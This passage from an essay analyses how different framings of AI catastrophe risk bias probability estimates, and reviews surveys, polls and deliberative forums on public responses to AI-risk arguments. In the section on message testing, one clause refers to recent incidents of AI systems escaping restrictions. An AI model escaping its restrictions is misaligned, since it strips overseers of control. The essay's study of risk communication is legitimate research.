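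A later experiment in the series was closer to forecasting about AI. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, judged the chances of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and gave it an average probability of 0.14%. The other group considered a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension, and gave an average of 0.47%. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion gave a reason for the break.

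A story such as *AI 2027* supplies many reasons of this kind. A reader who finds its ending plausible may have learned of a real possibility, and should then raise an estimate that had overlooked it. But if the reader thinks the whole story is more likely than its ending, the detail has misled them. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people mistakenly judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause, rather than how likely both are. Many analysts might reasonably have thought that an invasion of Poland would lead to a diplomatic break, but they also had to consider how unlikely the invasion was. A conditional chain makes people write down these two probabilities separately and multiply them, so the result can't be higher than the probability of any single event in the chain.

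### Which way each form pushes the estimate

People also misjudge numbers near the ends of the scale. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate how many deaths come from rare causes and underestimate how many come from common ones. If the same is true of probabilities about AI, the effect on the combined estimate depends on whether people add or multiply the parts.

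Adding the probabilities of many unlikely routes to catastrophe gives too high a total if people overrate each route, while multiplying the probabilities of many likely steps gives too low a result if they underrate each step. The second error is one source of the alleged multiple-stage fallacy. Naming the steps doesn't correct the underestimate, because each step is another condition that a catastrophe must meet, whereas each route is another way for it to happen. The table applies this reasoning to several ways of asking about the risk.

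| Form | Likely effect on the estimate of risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One question about "AI catastrophe" | too low | People overlook routes that nobody names |
| List of routes to catastrophe, added up | too high | Each named route gets too much probability |
| Detailed story that ends in catastrophe | too high | Causes make the ending seem more likely |
| Steps that must all happen for a catastrophe, multiplied | too low | People avoid numbers near 100% |
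| Steps that must all go right for survival, multiplied | too high | The same cautious numbers make survival look unlikely |

These are tendencies, and they can work against one another. The steps of a chain also form a story, which may make each later step seem more likely than it should. For example, the superforecasters' first answers to Carlsmith's premises multiplied to more than their direct estimate. Excessive caution in assigning each probability would, on its own, have made the product lower.

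The direction of the errors probably applies to AI more reliably than the size of any effect. Researchers can tell without knowing the future that 164% is too much or that a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts, and they found these mistakes among doctors and professional forecasters as well as students. But an error of 15 percentage points about natural deaths doesn't indicate how far a list of AI disasters would raise someone's P(doom). The experiments also can't show whether a particular estimate is too high, since a person who had overlooked a real danger should give a higher number after hearing about it.

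Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, this would mean describing how a catastrophe could be avoided in as much detail as how it could happen. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by less when they judge frequencies rather than probabilities, so asking "in how many of 1,000 possible futures?" may distort estimates less than asking "how likely is it?"

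## How public audiences respond to arguments about AI risk

The experiments on maps and split judgments mostly used topics such as tobacco harvests and heart attacks. Since 2024, several teams have tested arguments about AI, usually by asking people for their views before and after giving them something to read or hear.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

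About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and their mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) gave the same estimate both times, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

The median rose three times as much as the mean because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. Suppose five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%. If one of them moves from 50% to 70%, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by four. The mean is a better measure of how much the Harvard audience's answers changed.

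The survey also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so it asked for a conditional probability. Dev, who expects governments to slow AI down, would have answered 80% despite having a P(doom) of 20%. The 70% therefore can't be compared directly with the median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of 5%, which was made without that assumption.

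People who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(The other person who moved up had never heard the arguments before.)

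Before the event, familiarity had no clear relationship with people's estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher ones. This could reflect good reasoning, because people have more to learn from an argument the first time they hear it. It could also mean that newcomers didn't know the best replies. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour with Soares may have led some people to rate their familiarity lower than they would have beforehand.

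### What the likelihood ratios measure

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Here one hypothesis is that people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down. The other is that each had a chance *q* of going up, and the calculation sets *q* to the value that fits the data best. Since 29 of the 35 people who changed went up, that value is 29/35, or 83%:

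(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ = 3,734

Nobody had predicted 83%, and choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data gives it an unfair advantage. If only one person in the audience had changed their answer, the best-fitting *q* would have been 100% or 0%, depending on the direction of the change, and the method would have given 2 to 1 evidence of a trend in either case.

A fairer calculation averages over the values of *q* that seemed possible beforehand. If every value from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the ratio for the single person is 1:1, which is no evidence either way. For the whole audience it is 588:1, less than a sixth of the published figure. The ratio falls from 512:1 to about 51:1 for people with a little familiarity, and from 4:1 to about 1.3:1 for a downward trend among experts.

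Even 588 to 1 is strong evidence that something pushed answers up. But the ratio only compares an upward push with no push, so it can't identify the cause. People might have learned something true, liked the speaker, or felt that a higher answer was expected of them, and any of these would produce more rises than falls.

### Learning or persuasion

A control group would have helped to separate these causes. It could have heard an equally engaging speaker argue that AI is safe, or spent an hour on an unrelated subject. Without a control group, nobody knows how many people would have changed their answers just from thinking about the question for longer.

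The audience was also unusual. People chose to attend a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and 93% of the 89 agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who completed both. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure, but say that the survey's anonymity should have reduced the pressure.

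People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people were updating their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because a persuasive speaker with bad arguments could also make listeners more confident. Newcomers' confidence rose the most of any group, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour on one of the most disputed questions in the field.

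In the surveys, attendees gave a probability, a confidence level and an opinion about priorities, none of which can show whether they understood the disagreement any better. An attendee who went from 50% to 70% might be able to explain why Soares and a sceptic differ about alignment, or might remember only that a serious person was very worried. The organisers could have asked attendees for the best argument on each side before and after, as the team behind the adversarial collaboration did at the end of its project.

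### Ten arguments and a decoy

The Harvard audience heard many arguments together, so we can't tell which of them worked. Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments one at a time. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), they summarised the reasoning behind each. One argument, for example, is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals by themselves, but won't work out how to give those systems the right goals.

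AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants gave a probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated it, and gave their probability again. Some read a decoy that was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

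In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. The decoy argument was among the three worst at raising estimates but among the three that people found most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. How people rate an argument therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it changes their beliefs, which is a problem for anyone who chooses messages by asking audiences which ones they like.

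The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader of the post suggested that it may have reassured participants who already thought the risk was higher than the experts did. The argument mentioned that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but participants' median starting estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%. Someone who started at 11% and moved halfway towards the experts would end at 8%.

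Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a rival species. But this ranking is unreliable, because a few people could change it. If the poll divided 500 people evenly among 11 texts, each text had only about 45 readers. At the average rates, nine of those readers would raise their estimates and seven would lower them.

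The format made a larger difference. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. The two versions ran in separate polls, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. Another reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the counterarguments' effect or make estimates rise again. Something similar may have happened at Harvard, where Kestin raised objections and Soares could answer them immediately.

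People gave much lower probabilities when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider, perhaps because two of the buttons were for less than 1% and 1–5%. They also changed their answers more often with the slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

### An argument against a story

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) compared an argument with a scenario, using readers who knew much more about the technology. Field surveyed 111 graduate students, researchers and engineers in AI and randomly gave each of them one of four readings. The first was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short case for worrying about alignment. The second came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of Carlsmith's reviewers. The third was an older warning mainly about other technologies,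 and the fourth, the control, was an ordinary magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI.

People rated statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" before and after reading. Worry rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant differences between the readings. Readers found Russell's argument the most plausible.

Field suggests that the experts held settled worldviews that a short text couldn't shift. That may be true, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, a standard test misses a difference of 0.6 standard deviations about half the time. Students in Cullen and colleagues' study gained only slightly more than that from twelve weeks of argument mapping, so a detectable effect from a five-minute reading would be surprising in a sample this small.

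The readers' comments were more useful than their ratings for finding disagreements. When asked what they found least plausible, some readers objected to predicting AI progress by extending a trend line, and one complained that the text told a dramatic story without evidence. The first objection is to a particular step that someone could defend or give up.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by writing that models "think", changes readers' views of it. They randomly assigned Americans to different reading packets, and 815 people passed the comprehension test. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. But the 97 people who read a packet of articles about catastrophic risks came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety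 testing.

It was unclear whether they also became more worried about losing control of AI, which is central to many arguments about catastrophe. A warning may therefore make people feel worse about AI in general without clearly changing their view of that risk. The result on safety testing is also uncertain. The questions on that topic differed before and after, and Hou and colleagues didn't subtract the changes among people who had read the neutral packets, so some of the drop could come from the new questions.

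A third kind of evidence comes from headlines, which are how most people encounter AI risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its present-day harms or its benefits, or to a control group that saw nothing.

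Headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The second increase is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. The headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about present-day harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as critics had feared they would.

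After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that their question about capability mixed up how likely a disaster was with how bad it would be, so they began asking about the two separately. In the last experiment, people rated existential disasters as less likely than present-day harms but about equally significant if they happened, which a single question about "risk" would not have shown. It is hard to believe that anyone thinks human extinction would matter no more than biased software. Perhaps people rated both near the top of the ten-point scale, or imagined something much milder than extinction.

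None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see either a headline probability or the same risk laid out as a conditional chain, a tree or an argument map. The closest evidence comes from the AI Impacts poll, where the argument from expert opinion, which included a 5% figure, did poorly compared with arguments about mechanisms. The poll can't show whether the number, the appeal to experts or chance was responsible.

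### Making the danger feel close

A detailed scenario may affect people differently from an argument, by making a distant danger feel near. In two experiments on long-term risks involving science funding and satellites, *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested scenarios that an AI system personalised for each participant. These made the risks feel closer than an expert-written story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Their effect on attitudes was less reliable, perhaps because many people already had firm opinions about science funding. If the same is true of AI, readers of *AI 2027* could find the danger more real without changing their view of what governments should do.

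Campaigners often want to know which message will make people act, regardless of how it affects their estimates of the risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last.

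Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. But they asked people to choose between messages, which shows only which messages people prefer. A message about existential risk could come last in every set and still alarm anyone who saw it alone. The researchers also didn't measure whether anybody signed a petition or wrote to a politician. People in their focus groups cared about their jobs but seldom connected the threat to political action, which is a reason to doubt that messages about jobs would mobilise them.

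Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining the themes, starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then recent incidents in which AI systems escaped restrictions, and finally future catastrophe. The consultancy tested this order on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026 and found that it worked with men and women of both ideologies. The order makes each danger look like a continuation of the last. That may help people follow the case for concern, but it also persuades in the way a detailed story does, and focus groups without a randomised comparison can't separate these effects.

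### A weekend with both sides

A *deliberative poll* gives people much more time. The organisers survey a broadly representative group and give them briefing materials with arguments for and against proposals. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the survey again.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a community forum with Meta in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,545 participants from four countries spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should tell users they are talking to a bot. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which listed pros and cons for the proposals. Another 1,108 people answered the same two surveys as the participants but did not join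 the discussions.

The table shows participants' answers before and after.

| Country | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Had used a chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 78% | 82% | 62% | 74% |
| Germany | 56% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Spain | 66% | 75% | 64% | 74% |
| United States | 50% | 54% | 60% | 71% |

Participants became more positive about AI, but they also learned about its faults. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and by three or four in Brazil and Germany. Chatbots do reproduce such biases, so the rise suggests that participants gained knowledge as well as changing their opinions. A single question about whether AI is good or bad would not have shown this change.

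The arguments may not have caused all of the change. Many participants used a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, which could have improved their opinion of AI. The control group helps account for news and other outside events, but about 39% of those invited to the weekend took part, while 74% of the control group finished its surveys. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may react to new information differently from people who only fill in surveys.

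Chatbot users and non-users moved towards each other on most of the proposals they had initially disagreed about. AI experts and superforecasters, by contrast, hardly converged over months of debate. But the chatbot users and non-users had an easier task, because people can compromise on how much a chatbot should remember about its users in a way they can't on whether AI will kill everyone. Chang and colleagues' participants were also members of the public, most of whom had no reputation to protect on the question.

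### From probabilities to conditions

Later deliberations have covered more powerful AI and actual laws. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's rules for algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes separate control groups of 273 and 67 people.

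A month later, 503 people in the United States and India considered AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. But they were open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action.

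That answer has the same structure as a conditional probability. Someone who says "yes, if I can approve it first" has named a condition that would change their mind and that a developer could meet. The same person might have said no if asked only whether they trusted agents with their money. The Stanford lab ran the forum with industry partners, including Meta and Microsoft, that have an interest in public acceptance of agents, so it matters that people outside the industry had checked the materials.

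A Swiss *citizens' assembly*, in which a small group of residents writes recommendations, let its members choose the issues. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland, received 734 survey responses, and selected 40 volunteers with a range of ages, educations and political views. The volunteers met for four days in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI, then picked five issues and wrote 20 proposals. The survey came before the assembly, so it can't show how the assembly changed anyone's opinions.

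In that survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. But when people could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, 21% of the choices went to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI and 36% to privacy. The assembly's five issues were the role of the state, education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible practices. Loss of control wasn't one of them, although the members' opening statement called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. People who worry about uncontrollable AI when a survey mentions it may still put other problems first when they set the agenda.
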